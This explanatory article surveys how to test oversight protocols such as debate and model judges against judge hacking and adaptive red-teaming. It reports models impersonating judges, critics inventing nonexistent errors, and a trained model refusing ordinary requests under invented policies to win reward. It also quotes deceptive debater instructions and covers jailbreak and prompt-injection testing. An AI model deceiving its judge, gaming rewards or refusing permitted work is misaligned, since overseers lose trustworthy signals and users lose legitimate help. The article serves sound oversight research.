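Selecting against the judge alone makes the proposer win more often but be right less often. This is judge hacking, even though nobody told the proposer to deceive. Adding a critic reverses the loss of accuracy. Selecting the critic's best attacks doesn't raise accuracy further, because the harsher critiques lower the scores without changing the order of the solutions. If B had scored 0.90 and 0.30 after its two critiques, its average would have been 0.60 with the unselected critic and 0.45 with the best-of-2 critic. B would then have stayed ahead of A with the unselected critic but fallen behind with the best-of-2 critic, and the proposer's accuracy would have risen from 26% to 70%.

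### Results with real models

Arcadia Alignment ran the procedure on 28 questions from LiveCodeBench (competitive programming), ARC-AGI-1 (coloured-grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the formal language Lean). Claude Sonnet 4.6 played the proposer and the critic, and Qwen3.6-35B, a weaker open model, was the main judge. The researchers chose questions that Sonnet answered correctly in more than 5% but no more than 60% of attempts. They told the critic not to concede, so it had to argue dishonestly whenever the solution was right.

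On the programming problems, selecting the proposer's solutions against the judge alone raised wins and lowered accuracy, as in the invented example. With a critic, selection raised accuracy instead, and a rebuttal raised it further. On the puzzles, selecting against the judge alone improved accuracy by about 20 percentage points, so a weak judge isn't always easy to exploit. On the Lean proofs, the critic reduced judge hacking, but the rebuttal increased the proposer's wins and lowered its accuracy.

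The researchers also gave the proposer as many extra thinking tokens as the longest debate used. Debate still did better on the programming problems and the puzzles, but the extra thinking helped more on the proofs.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* also found that a single critique provided most of debate's benefit, but removing the rebuttals made no measurable difference. This may be because the critic's instructions allowed it to agree with a correct solution, which left the proposer less to rebut. Arcadia Alignment's critic attacked every solution, so a rebuttal could correct false accusations.

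Selecting the most damaging critiques made no detectable difference to accuracy on any of the three tasks. A better critic could still help, because the proposer's solutions may not have been selected strongly enough to defeat an ordinary critic, and the estimates become noisier as selection increases. When the proposer uses best-of-20 on a pool of 50 solutions, the top five receive 88% of the weight, so the accuracy for each question depends mostly on whether those five are right.

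The "unselected" critic also started from a higher level than one might expect, because the procedure averages the judge's score over 50 critiques of each solution, which is far more informative than using one. A follow-up analysis found that averaging over more critiques helped a lot, while selecting the harshest ones did little except on programming problems with a rebuttal. An evaluator who uses only one or two critiques per solution shouldn't expect the same benefit.

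On five of the ten programming problems, selecting the critic's best attacks did improve accuracy, apparently because it favoured critiques with a numerical counterexample. One of these problems asks how many random moves, on average, a token needs to visit every point on a star-shaped network. The proposer had guessed a formula from the single worked example. In a weak critique, the critic found no case where the formula failed, and the judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. In a stronger critique, the critic tested a star with two arms of length one, where the formula gives 6, and said the correct value was 4, which lowered the judge's estimate to zero.

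Both the formula and the critique are wrong. The token's first move takes it to the end of one arm, and reaching the other end takes four more moves on average, so the correct value is 5. Arcadia Alignment presents the critique as a successful counterexample, and the judge did reach the right verdict. But selecting by the judge's score can't distinguish a valid counterexample from a confident miscalculation, and the same kind of miscalculation might persuade the judge to reject a correct solution.

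### The cost, and what sampling misses

The full tree for one question had 50 solutions, 2,500 critiques and 50,000 rebuttals. Generating it took about 52,500 calls to the debater model and cost about $500, while judging added about $3. Almost all of the expense came from the rebuttals. At the same price per call, a tree without them would cost about $24, and a tree with one more round of 20 replies to each rebuttal would cost about $10,000.

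To keep costs down, the researchers turned off Sonnet's hidden reasoning. As a result, the critic often raised several supposed flaws and retracted them partway through its critique before finding a real one. By then, the retractions had given the judge reason to distrust it. A critic that could reason first might have done better. The judge also gave only a one-word verdict in the main experiments, although letting it reason on the programming problems changed little.

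A more basic limitation is that best-of-N handles each question separately. Suppose a certain phrase makes the judge slightly more likely to accept any solution. Training would reward the phrase on thousands of questions, and the model would learn to use it routinely. Best-of-N might select a solution containing the phrase on one question, but would carry nothing over to the next.

Best-of-N is also unlikely to find outputs that the model almost never produces, because it can multiply an output's probability by at most *n*. If a trick appears in one of every 10,000 solutions, best-of-20 will use it at most 0.2% of the time, even if the selection step always picks it. Using it 90% of the time would require about 23,000 samples per question. Training can reach that rate gradually, because each increase in the trick's frequency gives the model more chances to be rewarded for it.

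This makes failures under best-of-N more informative than successes. If selecting from 50 ordinary solutions lowers accuracy, a player trained against the same judge will probably find the same weakness. If accuracy rises, the protocol may still fail against a trained player. Arcadia Alignment describes success under selection as necessary but not sufficient for training to succeed. "Necessary" may be too strong, because training could teach a critic to find errors that it misses in all 50 attempts.

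### Evolving the instructions

Prompt optimisation can find strategies that work on more than one question. *Optimizing for Persuasion Improves LLM Generalization* (Reedi, Gaven and colleagues, 2025) began with 35 short instructions for debaters on questions about stories, five in each of seven families, including rational argument, flattery and deception. The deception instructions included "You lie" and "You invent data". The instructions competed in a tournament before a model judge. For 20 generations, the researchers took six of the families, discarded the worst half of each and had a model write variations on the rest. In the seventh family, they kept the worst instructions as a control.

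In the run shown in detail, rational argument led for most of the tournament, but deception overtook it in the last two generations. An evaluator who had stopped slightly earlier would have missed this. However, one run can't establish that deception would keep winning. Each instruction was also used to argue for both right and wrong answers, and its rating combines the two, so the ratings don't show whether the deceptive instructions were good at making wrong answers win. To build a dishonest opponent, an evaluator should rate each instruction only on the debates in which it is used to defend the wrong answer.

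The evolved instructions were more persuasive than an equal number that a model wrote without feedback from the tournament, with an average rating of 544 compared with 412. Reedi and colleagues regard writing instructions without this feedback as a form of best-of-N applied to strategies instead of individual answers. The instructions evolved to persuade also did about as well on new questions as on the tournament questions, so they weren't just tricks for particular stories.

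People can also read these strategies easily, which helps them work out why a protocol failed. But the search doesn't change the debater's weights, so a model that argues badly for false answers may still do so even with the best instructions the search can find.

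## Training the players against the judge

A player that is bad at defending false answers can become good at it through training if the judge rewards it for doing so. Training the players on the judge's verdicts is the strongest test of an oversight protocol currently available, because the evaluator can observe what trained players do instead of guessing.

The experimenters choose tasks with known answers but keep the answer key out of the training, so the players earn reward only by winning the judge's votes. Throughout the run, they regularly test the players and the judge on questions that the players haven't trained on, and use the key to track how often the proposer is right and how well the judge distinguishes right solutions from wrong ones.

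| Proposer's reward | Judge's reliability | Proposer's accuracy | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rises | Steady | Rises | The proposer is learning the task |
| Rises | Falls | Flat or falls | The proposer is hacking the judge |
| Falls | Falls, mostly because the judge rejects right solutions | Rises or falls | The critic is hacking the judge |

### Debate training with a frozen judge

Early attempts had modest results. In 2023, Ansh Radhakrishnan tried training models to debate but found no significant gain in accuracy. In 2024, Arnesen and colleagues trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, to debate questions about stories. The model wrote two versions of each speech, and training favoured the version that left the judge more confident in the debater's side. The judge was four percentage points more accurate with the fully trained debaters than with debaters that had only learned to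 imitate earlier debates. Training also made consultants more persuasive, but it didn't make the judge more accurate with them. The trained debaters quoted the story almost twice as much as before, while the trained consultants mostly repeated their own quotations.

Because the experimenters assigned the answers, these studies could show whether debate training helps a judge, but not whether it teaches a model to give better answers. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues let the proposer choose its own answer. The proposer and critic were the same model, in the class of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, with different instructions. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, whose weights never changed. The problems resembled those in the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a competition for strong school students. Before training, the proposer solved slightly fewer of them than the judge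 could, but it soon overtook the judge.

Both players reasoned privately before writing, so the judge saw only the solution and the critique. The judge voted eight times on whether the final answer was right, and these votes determined both players' rewards. The critic had a limit of 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and lost reward in proportion to any excess. About half of each batch of examples trained the model as the proposer, and the rest trained it as the critic. For each problem, the researchers picked one turn at random and had the model write several versions of it. They then continued each version to a verdict and used the rewards to update the model.

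Training with debate reached a peak accuracy of 74.7%, compared with 72.6% for training against the same judge without a critic and 77.3% for training on the answer key. The 45% recovery figure given earlier comes from these peaks.

That percentage is very uncertain. The published intervals imply that debate's true advantage is between about 0.7 and 3.5 percentage points, and that debate could recover anywhere from about 17% to almost 80% of the gap. Even these ranges are too narrow, because the researchers treated repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. They had four debate runs, three runs without a critic and only one with the answer key.

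The results after the peak matter more. Without a critic, the proposer's accuracy fell while its reward kept rising, and the judge's Matthews coefficient declined steadily. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial, often repeating the proposer's steps and accepting claims without justification. The proposer learned to use authoritative language, declare problems flawed, and impersonate the judge. With a critic, the judge stayed reliable for much longer and the proposer's accuracy stayed near its peak. Training for too long would therefore do much less harm with debate.

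Testing a model on new problems doesn't catch judge hacking if the developer looks only at the reward, though it is a common way to catch a model that has memorised its training data. In these experiments, the gap in reward between training problems and new ones was much larger for the model trained on the answer key than for the models trained on verdicts. Kenton and colleagues suggest that a trick that fools the judge may work on almost any problem, whereas mathematical skills are more specific.

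### Early players against late ones

A stable win rate doesn't show that the players have stopped changing. If the proposer and critic improve at the same pace, each may keep winning about as often as before. They may also cycle through the same strategies. The critic might learn one kind of attack, switch to another once the proposer can answer it, and return to the first when the proposer can no longer answer it.

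Kenton and colleagues checked for this in the run with a 100-word limit by pairing each version of the proposer with critics from slightly earlier and slightly later in training. During roughly the first 40% of the run, later proposers won more often against the same critic. Later critics also did better against the same proposer, but only during roughly the first 25%. After that, neither player showed consistent improvement, and there was no clear sign of a cycle.

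However, each proposer faced only critics from within 5% of the run on either side. Such a narrow comparison could make a slow cycle look like steady progress. To detect a cycle, an evaluator would need to save versions from the whole run and match the final critic against the earliest proposers as well as recent ones. Arnesen and colleagues ran this kind of tournament among their debaters. The fully trained debater won 82.5% of its debates against the version from before this training, so it had not lost the ability to beat its starting point.

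These matches still depend on the judge's opinion. A critic from late in training might beat proposers from early in training because it finds more errors or because it bluffs better. The evaluator can tell which by using the answer key to measure how often the judge rejects right solutions and how often it rejects wrong ones. If the critic has become better at finding errors, the judge should reject more wrong solutions but not more right ones.

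### Instructions that training overrode

In another experiment, Kenton and colleagues told the proposer to give wrong final answers. At first, it jumped to conclusions that its own working didn't support, and sometimes revealed the instruction with remarks such as "Wait, I was supposed to give a wrong answer". As training continued, it stopped following the instruction and solved the problems normally. Its peak accuracy was similar to that of a proposer with ordinary instructions, with or without a critic. The researchers think that solving the problem was an easier way to win than defending a wrong answer.

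Training also overrode instructions to be honest. The standard instructions told the critic to confirm correct solutions and warned that misleading the judge would be a failure. The critic often conceded early in training, but by the end it rarely did, and it behaved just like a critic instructed to make the strongest case against every solution. The critic's reward depended on the judge rejecting the solution, whether or not the solution was right.

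The players kept following instructions to mislead only when misleading helped them win. In a run with a weakened judge, the researchers told both players to mislead. The proposer again learned to solve the problems, but the critic claimed to find arithmetic errors that didn't exist, and the judge accepted those claims. Training didn't correct this, because the critic was winning.

A model prompted to lie is therefore a poor stand-in for the adversary that training produces. Training may make the liar honest, or teach a player with honest instructions to bluff. An evaluator who tests only the prompted version could miss either change. Kenton and colleagues describe prompting as a mild stress test, since dishonesty learned through training may be harder to remove. Brown, Kirch and colleagues found that deliberate underperformance on one topic faded more slowly than underperformance elsewhere,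 especially in longer debates.

### When the critic hacks the judge

A critic can learn to exploit the judge as well as expose a dishonest proposer. Kenton and colleagues contrast their results with a concurrent experiment in which the proposer's accuracy rose while the critic learned to make spurious attacks. Both players were copies of Qwen3-30B-A3B, an open model, and the judge was the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B. After the first 50 training steps, the judge agreed with the answer key much less often, mainly because it rejected more correct solutions. The critic learned to call a solution correct in its first turn and wrong in the fourth and final turn of the debate, when the proposer could no longer reply. With a stronger judge, the same problem developed more gradually.

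It may seem odd that the proposer improved while the judge was rejecting its correct work. The explanation is probably that training compared several attempts at the same problem and reinforced those with above-average rewards. What matters then is how much more often the judge accepts right solutions than wrong ones:

training signal = P(accept | right) − P(accept | wrong)

Suppose 80% of a proposer's solutions are right. One judge, made too sceptical by a harsh critic, accepts 10% of the right solutions and 2% of the wrong ones. Only 28% of its verdicts are correct, but right solutions still get a higher reward on average, so training favours them. Another judge accepts 95% of all solutions, whether right or wrong. Its verdicts are correct 77% of the time, but right and wrong solutions get the same average reward, so training doesn't favour the right ones.

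The harsh critic still slows learning. With eight attempts per problem, the first judge would reject all eight about half the time, and the proposer would then have no accepted attempt to learn from. If the judge rejected everything, the training signal would disappear. This may have happened in Kenton and colleagues' preliminary runs without a word limit, in which the critic hacked the judge and accuracy collapsed.

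The word limit is the best-supported reason the main results of the two experiments differ, because when it was removed, critics from the same family of models hacked the judge. Kenton and colleagues believe that debate training leads players to hack the judge by default unless the experimenters restrict them. But a critic limited to 150 words may be unable to explain a subtle error, so a limit that prevents bluffing could also hide some of debate's benefits.

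The difficulty of the problems may matter too. Kenton and colleagues say that the Qwen model could already solve most of the problems in the concurrent experiment, and that its judge could already assess most of the solutions. Zhou (2026), in *More Convincing, Not More Correct*, derives a limit that helps explain why this matters. If *a* is the proposer's accuracy, then:

share of solutions the judge accepts − *a* ≤ 1 − *a*

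A proposer that is right 95% of the time can raise its acceptance rate at most five percentage points above its accuracy, because only 5% of its solutions are wrong. But a critic could persuade the judge to reject any of the 95% that are right. On an easy dataset, most observable judge hacking will therefore come from the critic.

Zhou trained a small Qwen3 model on its own verdicts about school mathematics, without letting it write out its reasoning. The share of answers it accepted rose from 72% to 94%, but the share that were right stayed at about 20%. With step-by-step reasoning, the model got about 84% of a similar set of problems right, and acceptance exceeded accuracy by only nine points. Training on correct answers instead of verdicts did not widen the gap, so the judge's reward, not the training method, caused the widening.

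Kenton and colleagues suspect that the easy problems led the other researchers to weaken their players by limiting private reasoning to 768 tokens. This gave the proposer more room to improve, but some of its mistakes may have come from running out of tokens. Kenton and colleagues also used stronger models and updated all their weights, so we can't tell from the two experiments how much each difference mattered.

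The researchers also argue that a protocol can succeed even if it teaches the critic to lie, as long as the proposer becomes more accurate. A developer would discard the critic after training and use only the proposer's first answer. In a post about the work, Kenton and colleagues compare the critic to a defence lawyer, who should argue as strongly as possible whatever the facts are.

This argument is weaker when one model plays both roles, because the weights that produce the final answers were also trained on successful bluffs. The experiment measured mathematical accuracy, not whether the trained model became more deceptive in other settings. An evaluator could test for this by comparing the model's honesty before and after training, or by giving the critic its own weights, which would take twice as much memory.

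### How fast a judge becomes unreliable

In Kenton and colleagues' experiments, the weakened judge started out less reliable than the standard judge, but with a rebuttal its reliability declined about as fast as the standard judge's did without one. The researchers suggest that the rate of decline may matter more than the judge's initial reliability for how well the proposer's accuracy holds up.

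For example, suppose that every 100 training steps, one judge's Matthews coefficient falls by 0.05 and another's falls by 0.01. If the first starts at 0.70 and the second at 0.50, then after 600 steps the first is at 0.40 and the second is at 0.44. An evaluator who tested both on a fixed set of solutions would choose the first judge, although the second would be better for a long training run.

A fixed dataset can measure only how well a judge performs before the players train against it. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* tests how well that starting performance predicts what happens during training. It covers 12 combinations of a small trained model and a frozen judge, all on school mathematics and without a critic. The table shows results for the smaller of the two trained models, which has half a billion parameters. The starting score is the judge's AUROC for telling right solutions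 from wrong ones. The last two columns use a "fooled fraction", which is 0% when the judge accepts wrong answers as often as it did at the start and 100% when it accepts every wrong answer.

| Judge | AUROC at the start | Steps until 50% fooled | Fooled fraction, steps 101–150 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 0.885 | 192 | 37% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 0.844 | 26 | 82% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.842 | 44 | 67% |
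| OLMo 2 7B | 0.829 | 25 | 85% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.762 | 39 | 83% |
| OLMo 2 1B | 0.759 | 19 | 99% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 0.740 | 19 | 98% |

The 192 steps for Qwen2.5 7B are a statistical estimate, because most of its runs ended before the judge was 50% fooled.

Judges with better starting scores generally ended up less fooled, with a correlation of −0.69 across all 12 combinations. A fixed dataset therefore provides some information about how badly a judge will fail, but it was less useful for predicting how soon. Qwen2.5 3B and Llama 3.1 8B had almost identical starting scores, but the Llama judge lasted much longer. Llama 3.2 3B started well below OLMo 2 7B and also lasted longer. The correlation between starting score and speed was 0.51, with an uncertainty range that included zero.

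In both comparisons planned in advance, the judge with the larger capability advantage over the model in training was fooled sooner, the opposite of what one might expect. In one, a judge with about six times as many parameters as the trained model became 30% fooled 2.6 times sooner than a judge with about five times as many. But nearly all the judges were at least as large as the models they judged, so the study provides little evidence about the case that matters most for oversight, a judge much weaker than the player.

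The number of training steps is also a crude measure of speed, because a larger learning rate changes the model more in each step. In that comparison, the judge that lasted longer failed after 2.3 times as much change in the model's outputs, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, as the judge that failed sooner.

Accuracy can be misleading too. In one of these combinations, the accuracy of randomly sampled answers rose by 23 percentage points in the first 50 steps. When the model always chose the most likely next word, its accuracy rose by only 3.5 points, which could easily be chance. The model was mostly becoming more consistent, not better at mathematics. Experimenters should therefore generate answers the same way at every stage, and ideally report both kinds of accuracy.

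*Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* provides a clearer case of a fixed test ranking judges in the wrong order. The researchers trained small judges to imitate how a larger model, gpt-oss-120b, scored answers to general requests. A 14-billion-parameter judge that scored answers immediately reached 87.8 on a measure of agreement with the larger model, where 100 is perfect. A 4-billion-parameter judge that reasoned first reached 85.9. But models trained with the 14-billion-parameter judge eventually scored badly with gpt-oss-120b, while a Llama model trained with the smaller, reasoning judge scored very well.

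### Using a stronger judge as the answer key

The Llama model got its high scores by hacking the judge. It had learned to refuse ordinary requests, invent a policy that prohibited them, and add a note praising its own refusal. When a user asked for an essay about good habits, for example, it claimed the rules forbade writing essays. Even after the researchers changed gpt-oss-120b's instructions to warn against the trick, it kept giving such answers high scores. On a public test of creative writing, with GPT-4.1 as the judge, the Llama model beat Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

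This makes the training test harder to extend beyond mathematics. For tasks whose answers can't be checked automatically, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful judge, kept out of training, in place of the answer key. If the trained model fools both judges, all three curves will look good. Its reward will rise, the training judge will still agree with the stronger one, and the model's apparent accuracy will improve.

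Training length matters here as well. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, the scores given by gpt-oss-120b rose slowly until somewhere between 700 and 1,000 steps, then rose quickly as the model being trained apparently discovered the trick. An evaluator who stopped after 500 steps might have seen only gradual improvement.

The two judges were also closely related, because the small judge had learned from gpt-oss-120b's written reasoning as well as its scores. Small judges trained without that reasoning did not produce models that gpt-oss-120b rated highly. Replacing the answer key with a judge from an unrelated family might therefore help, but wouldn't fully solve the problem. Zhou had judges from other families assess the wrong answers of the Qwen model trained on its own verdicts. After training, a Llama judge accepted 57% of them, up from 48%,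 and a Gemma judge accepted 92%, up from 76%. Even requiring Qwen, Llama and Gemma judges to agree let through 55%.

Zhou found a much more effective defence for problems that the judge can solve. A judge told to rework the problem while checking an answer still accepted 72% of the wrong answers. When the judge had to commit to its own answer before using the one it was judging, it accepted only about 1%, because a wrong answer could pass only if the judge independently made the same mistake. But Zhou's judge could solve about 93% of the problems itself. A judge that can't solve a problem would reject right answers too, so this method helps least with the problems that most need oversight.

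For open-ended tasks, people therefore need to read some of the winning outputs, especially after a sudden rise in the score. A person would quickly notice if a winning output refused to write the essay, but a subtler trick might fool both the person and the stronger judge.

### Narrow tasks, tuning and cost

The evidence for debate training is still narrow. Kenton and colleagues tested it only on competition mathematics, where an answer is either right or wrong, and only with a judge from the same family as the players. In work that involves value judgements, a flattering or plausible argument could be harder to tell from a sound one.

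Mathematics may be an unusually hard test of debate in one respect. The judge had to decide whether the final answer was right, even if the critic had found a flaw in the reasoning. A flawed solution can still reach the right answer, so the judge might have to solve the problem itself. Debate could work better on tasks where finding a serious error is enough to reject the work.

Debate training also needed careful tuning. The researchers reduced the learning rate to a quarter of its usual value to keep two-player training stable, and added the word limits after the early failures. Other ideas didn't work. Asking the judge to choose between two solutions led to faster hacking than having it assess one at a time, and making the proposer write in short, numbered steps lowered its peak accuracy.

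The researchers did not use the answer key in training, but it let them see which settings worked. A developer working on a task without a key would have to choose settings some other way, perhaps by copying those that worked for mathematics. An evaluator can test whether copying is safe by choosing settings on one task and applying them unchanged to another. The evaluator should report every configuration tried, because publishing only the successful one would make the protocol look more reliable than it is.

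Cost limits how many configurations an evaluator can try. Debate took longer to reach its peak than training without a critic, partly because only half of each batch trained the proposer. In the concurrent experiment, 100 training steps with a fairly small open model cost about $250. At that rate, testing four configurations three times each would cost about $3,000, and larger models would cost far more. An evaluator with a limited budget can use best-of-N to eliminate judges that fail under light pressure, then pay for several complete training runs with the remaining judges.

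## Red-teaming that adapts to the protocol

Training builds on what a player already does some of the time, so it can miss dishonest strategies that an untrained model would almost never use. A skilled debater can plan such a strategy, watch how the judge reacts, and return the next day with a better version. Adaptive red-teaming uses attackers who work this way, whether people or AI systems, to measure how hard it is to get a wrong verdict. Unlike training, it is also practical with human judges.

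### Fixed attacks and attackers who respond

Most of the evidence on adaptation comes from a neighbouring field, the testing of safeguards meant to stop language models from following harmful or malicious instructions. The simplest such test uses a list of attacks written before the safeguard existed. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) examined 12 safeguards, most of which had originally shown attack success rates near zero. Attackers who adapted to each safeguard succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of them.

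The gap between fixed and adaptive attacks is sometimes smaller. The defence in *Composable Trust for Language Models* (2026) stopped 94% of a fixed set of attacks and 87% of those from attackers designed to break it. Results on fixed prompts can also predict live behaviour, as they did for the safety training that held up in multi-turn audits.

Some comparisons exaggerate the gap between fixed and adaptive tests. In *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026), defences that rarely failed on a fixed set failed up to 50% of the time against adaptive attacks. But the adaptive tests used a vulnerable subset of 40 of the 420 fixed cases, because running every attack on every case would have taken too many resources. Part of the increase may therefore come from the choice of cases.

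Tests of model judges have the same weakness as fixed attack lists. *LLMs Cannot Reliably Judge (Yet?)* (2025) measures how well model judges withstand manipulation, but it uses conversation histories written in advance. It leaves out attackers who watch the replies and adjust, because testing them would require an interactive evaluation. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026), every reported number comes from an attacker who knows the defence, and the paper names the one defence that was not tested this way for lack of resources. The same rule would suit tests of oversight.

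### What to decide before the first attempt

An attack success rate estimates a probability, but Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that evaluators often don't say which one. They recommend specifying a threat model, which sets out the attackers' goals, the criterion for success, and the attackers' information and resources. For debate, the goal might be to make the judge choose the wrong answer to a question from the task bank, and the attackers might have read 20 earlier debates with the same judge.

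It makes sense to tell the attackers a lot, because a model trained on the judge's verdicts would learn from thousands of them, and attackers who know only the rules are a weak substitute for such a model. One group of attackers in *Composable Trust for Language Models* saw only ordinary answers and couldn't tell whether an attack had worked. A debater who learns the verdict is better off, and one who sees the judge's probability after each round is better off still. Running the test with and without such information would show how much a protocol depends on keeping it secret.

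Choosing attackers partly involves a tradeoff between ingenuity and volume. Experts are the most likely to invent a new strategy, but they are scarce. Paid crowds are easier to recruit but may not try very hard. Barnes, Christiano and colleagues found in *Writeup: Progress on AI Safety via Debate* that crowd workers who judged debates tried to finish as fast as possible, and crowd workers paid per attack would have the same incentive. Automated attackers can make thousands of attempts and repeat them after every change to the protocol. However, a model attacker may share the judge's blind spots, or argue badly for false answers, as many prompted debaters do. An evaluator could have experts look for strategies, then use models to try them on many more questions.

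An attack's measured success rate can depend more on how success is defined than on what the attackers do. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, scored one type of attack in two ways. It succeeded 96.0% of the time when success meant that the response contained no standard refusal phrase, and 2.7% of the time when a model had to rate the response as specific and convincing. Many responses contained no refusal but didn't answer the request either.

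In a debate scored against an answer key, a wrong verdict doesn't prove that an attack worked, because a judge who guesses between two answers is wrong half the time. An attacker who faced such a judge five times would have a 97% chance of at least one apparent success by luck alone. Attackers who can choose their own questions may also win by finding ones where the answer key is wrong.

A two-stage test avoids most of this. The attackers first develop a strategy in practice sessions, which are not scored, so lucky wins there don't affect the result. They then use the strategy unchanged on new questions before new judges, and the evaluator compares the judges' error rate with the rate against an ordinary dishonest player.

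### Success as a curve over attempts

Two common measures of red-teaming can give opposite impressions of the same system. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) gives both the share of individual attempts that succeeded and the share of scenarios in which at least one attempt did. In several areas, such as hacking and influence operations, attempts rarely succeeded, but a persistent automated search could succeed at least once in most scenarios.

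Comparing attack success rates is meaningless when one method gets many attempts at each request and the other gets one. Chouldechova and colleagues describe a published comparison in which one attack method scored 89% with 392 attempts per request and another scored 31% with one. An attack that works 1% of the time has a 98% chance of succeeding at least once in 392 independent attempts.

Changing the budget can also reverse the ranking of attack methods. In one of Nguyen and colleagues' tests, one method led another by 32 percentage points but fell 50 points behind when both were limited to five responses. This change also altered how the first method organised its search, so the number of responses may not explain the whole reversal.

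The evaluator of an oversight protocol can plot the judges' error rate against the amount of practice the attackers have had, which avoids having to choose a single budget. The figures in this table are invented.

| Practice sessions | Judges wrong under protocol A | Judges wrong under protocol B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 20% |
| 5 | 16% | 22% |
| 20 | 29% | 24% |
| 50 | 41% | 25% |

Someone who tested only unpractised attackers would choose protocol A, but protocol B is better for training, where the players get far more than 50 sessions.

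The average number of attempts before the first success summarises such a curve poorly. In *LLMail-Inject* (2025), a public contest, teams tried to get past three defences. Those that succeeded had made an average of 89, 159 and 506 earlier submissions against the respective defences, with standard deviations of 426, 519 and 948. If every attempt had the same chance of success, the standard deviation would be about equal to the average. The much larger spread suggests that teams differed greatly in skill or that their chances changed as they learned, so a single success rate per attempt would describe few of them.

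Those averages also leave out the teams that never succeeded. Suppose 20 attackers try to fool a judge. Four succeed within ten sessions, eight give up after ten, and four of the remaining eight succeed by the fiftieth. Only 40% of the attackers succeeded. The Kaplan–Meier method, which medical researchers use when patients leave a trial early, counts each attacker only for as long as they kept trying:

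success by session 50 = 1 − (16/20) × (4/8) = 60%

This assumes that the attackers who gave up would have done as well as those who continued. If they gave up because they ran out of ideas, the true figure is closer to 40%, so an evaluator should report both numbers.

Stopping at the first success also inflates the estimated success rate. If every attempt has a 10% chance of success and each attacker stops after one success, dividing one by each attacker's number of attempts gives an average estimate of about 26%. Dividing total successes by total attempts across all attackers removes most of this bias.

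An evaluator therefore needs to decide before starting when to stop. UK AISI has released a tool called optstop that continues an evaluation where uncertainty is high and stops where estimates are precise or stable enough. This saves money when the success rate is constant, but a stable estimate can mislead if the attackers are still learning, because one of them may have a new idea after a long flat stretch. Giving every attacker a minimum budget reduces this risk.

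Researchers can also extrapolate the curve. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used 100 to 1,000 test queries to forecast the worst risk among 1,000 to 10,000 others. The forecasts were noisy but accurate enough to flag risks that ordinary tests would miss. Both sets of queries came from the same pool, so the forecasts may not hold for an attacker who learns, because that attacker will ask questions unlike those in the test.

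### What it means to find nothing

If attackers never succeed, the success rate may still be above zero. With a true rate of *p*, the probability of no success in 300 independent attempts is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰. The highest rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence is the one that makes this probability 5%:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 1%

If all *n* attempts fail, the 95% upper limit on the attack success rate is about 3/*n*, once *n* is above about 30. Getting the limit down to 0.1% therefore takes about 3,000 attempts. In *Composable Trust for Language Models*, attackers failed in all 12 attempts to authorise a forbidden action, which on its own is compatible with a success rate of up to 22%. The paper also checks its guarantee by exhaustive enumeration, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the 12 attempts alone.

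Even with a 1% limit on the chance of success per attempt, an attacker could win about 100 times in 10,000 exchanges.

The limit applies only to attackers like those in the test. If the 300 attempts came from students in one-hour sessions, the limit does not cover a professional who prepares for a month, or a more capable model. Attempts by the same person are also correlated. If three people made 100 attempts each, and the correlation between any two attempts by the same person was 0.1, the correction for repeated judges, applied here to attackers, would reduce the 300 attempts to the equivalent of about 28 independent ones. The limit would then rise to roughly 10%.

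Learning is a more serious problem for the calculation, because it changes an attacker's chance of success from one attempt to the next. The 1% limit then applies to the average chance over the 300 attempts, and the chance on attempt 301 may be much higher. Against the strongest defence in *LLMail-Inject*, the teams that eventually succeeded had failed 506 times on average, so a test that stopped each team at 300 attempts would have recorded some of them as harmless.

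Counting attackers is safer than counting attempts. If 20 independent attackers each use a full budget and none succeeds, then at 95% confidence up to 14% of similar attackers might succeed with the same budget. This is a much weaker claim than "below 1%", but it stays valid if the attackers learn from one attempt to the next.

### Human debaters on the dishonest side

The most instructive red-teaming of debate took place at OpenAI in late 2019. Irving, who had co-written the original proposal, was one of the four main researchers. Two people who understood a physics problem argued before a judge who didn't, and one defended a clearly worse answer. One problem asked what happens to the water level when a floating ice cube containing a large air bubble melts.

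Dishonest debaters often won by keeping the debate away from the weak parts of their case. In a debate about floating ice, the honest debater asked whether the answer would change if the ice had uneven density. The dishonest debater pretended not to understand and asked a different question. Dishonest debaters also divided problems misleadingly, then made claims that were individually true but led to the wrong answer. Judges struggled to track which objections the debaters had addressed. Even very capable and motivated judges who spent about an hour on a debate weren't reliable.

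The researchers responded by changing the rules and attacking again. They first had each round focus on a single disputed claim from the previous round. Dishonest debaters then exploited vague wording, choosing whichever meaning suited them when challenged. The next version let debaters question several copies of their opponent that couldn't communicate, so that shifting meanings would produce contradictions. (With people, a team of two could approximate this.) That seemed to help, but dishonest debaters could still make arguments too large for either side to check, which became known as the obfuscated arguments problem.

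Each new rule changed which dishonest strategy worked, so recorded speeches from one version could not have revealed the weakness of the next. Barnes and colleagues also gave the dishonest debater an advantage so that the results wouldn't depend on a lucky choice. When several objections were in dispute, that debater could choose which one the next round would address.

They wanted judges to choose the right answer more than 90% of the time after at most ten minutes of reading. They considered this quicker to check than a statistical comparison with a baseline. Even so, ruling out an accuracy of 90% or less with 95% confidence takes at least 29 independent verdicts, all correct. The write-up shows that skilled people could beat these versions of debate, but it doesn't give the frequency of these failures.

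### Effort, pay and results that expire

An attempt can be a message that takes ten seconds to write or a debate that takes two hours. Nguyen and colleagues point out that equal numbers of attempts can also require different amounts of computation, because some automated attackers use additional models to plan. Two studies that both report "100 attempts" can therefore involve very different amounts of effort. Reporting hours, money and computation alongside attempts makes studies easier to compare, though it can't account for differences in skill.

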